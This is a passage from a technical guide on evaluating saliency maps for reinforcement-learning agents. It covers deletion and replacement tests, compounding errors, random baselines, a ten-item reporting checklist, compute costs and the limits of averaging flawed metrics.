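The deletion intervals for the first and third rows overlap, but the interval for their paired differences excludes zero. A ranking should report ties as Kim and Park do when they say that their method has no clear lead on deletion over removing one input at a time.

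The comparison is less convincing as evidence for the new method, IMPACT-VLA. It scores inputs by replacing them, rerunning the task and recording success. The test evaluates those scores in the same way and with the same replacement, so it is unsurprising that IMPACT-VLA does better than a method that looks only at the next action. Kim and Park tried four replacements, and the resulting rankings of inputs correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, but they compared the methods under only one replacement and tested only one controller.

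Compounding errors make return-based scores hard to interpret. After one changed move, the agent sees frames it would not otherwise have reached, and a map of the original frame no longer applies. Suppose disturbing the features that one map marks gives the agent a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, and disturbing another map's features gives it a 2% chance. The agent then survives 200 steps 13% of the time with the first map and 2% with the second. Both maps seem to mark essential features, although one map's features matter twice as much at each step. Disturbing only a few steps per episode would keep that difference visible in the scores.

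Errors can also cancel out. In Kim and Park's experiment, a later input often made up for the loss of an earlier one, and the robot could succeed without returning to its original path. So an unchanged game score doesn't prove that the agent ignored the feature.

Beechey and colleagues distinguish removing a feature in one state from removing it in every state. The first limits compounding and suits a map of a single frame, while the second measures how much the agent relies on the feature overall.

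A random comparison is essential here too, because almost any disturbance lowers the score if it lasts long enough. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024), which looks for the most important member of a team of agents, scales each change in reward by the change from disturbing a randomly chosen member, and averages over 500 episodes. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) ranks methods for finding critical moments rather than pixels. On Pong and a driving task, reward fell by 15% for its own method and by 13% and 12% for two others. These are averages of three runs, which are too few to show how much the results would vary, even though the reported standard deviations are small.

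Another option is to train new agents that see only the marked pixels, as *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does with five training runs per method. The new agents' scores show whether the marked pixels are enough to learn the game. Like ROAR, this tests new networks rather than the one being explained.

### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using saliency scores should report. They don't present the list as an agreed standard. The right-hand column gives example entries for an imagined study of Occlusion Sensitivity on an Atari agent.

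| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | DQN trained on Pac-Man; advantage of the chosen action |
| Features and display | Pixel positions, all four frames together; signed scores |
| Baseline | Black |
| Meaning of a missing feature | Patch painted black, rest of the frame unchanged |
| Path or sampling | Every position of a 2-pixel patch |
| Mathematical properties | Scores need not add up to the output |
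| Approximation and randomness | No sampling, so repeated runs give the same map |
| Sanity check | Similarity to the map after randomizing the weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | One measure of each, with settings |
| Known failures | Misses empty black space and features that can replace each other |

The list covers what a reader needs to reproduce a map. A benchmark paper that ranks methods should also report the number of agents and episodes, the scores of random maps and edge detectors, and the settings that the researchers tried and rejected.

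### What the procedure costs

Training the agents takes the most computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics card, or roughly four days per agent. At that rate, the five agents in the worked example would take about 20 days to train on one card, though training is unnecessary if someone has already published suitable agents.

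Making the maps takes much less computation. Three methods on 4,000 frames take 10 hours at three seconds per map, the limit in the Atari benchmark. Scoring four maps per frame, with two removal orders, two replacements and 84 steps per curve, takes 5.4 million runs of a small network, which a graphics card can process in large batches.

Cutting the frames per episode from 200 to 50 would reduce the mapping time to 2.5 hours. In the example, it would raise the standard error of the difference between A and B by only about 7%, provided the frames are far enough apart in time. The time saved is better used for more episodes or agents.

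Tests during play take more computation, because the disturbed agent reaches new frames that need new maps. An episode of 1,000 steps at three seconds per map takes 50 minutes, so 20 episodes for each of three methods take 50 hours. Kim and Park's method needs 2,688 simulated runs for a task with five phases.

### Does combining flawed metrics help?

Averaging several flawed metrics does not make a sound one when they share a flaw. Suppose every metric scores smooth maps 0.05 too high, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. Averaging 25 metrics reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.02 but leaves the 0.05 error unchanged, so the wrong answer looks more certain.

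Step 7 is to check whether an ordering holds under each metric separately, rather than averaging across metrics. This protects against a flaw in one metric but not a flaw shared by all of them. Insertion, ROAR and ROAD all tend to favour smooth maps, so when all three rank a smooth map higher, their agreement adds little evidence that it is better. A useful set includes metrics with different weaknesses and at least one test with a known answer.

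Requiring agreement can also lead researchers to reject a correct ordering because of a single bad metric. They can reduce this risk by dropping any metric that fails on random maps or planted hints, as long as they do so before seeing how it ranks the real methods.
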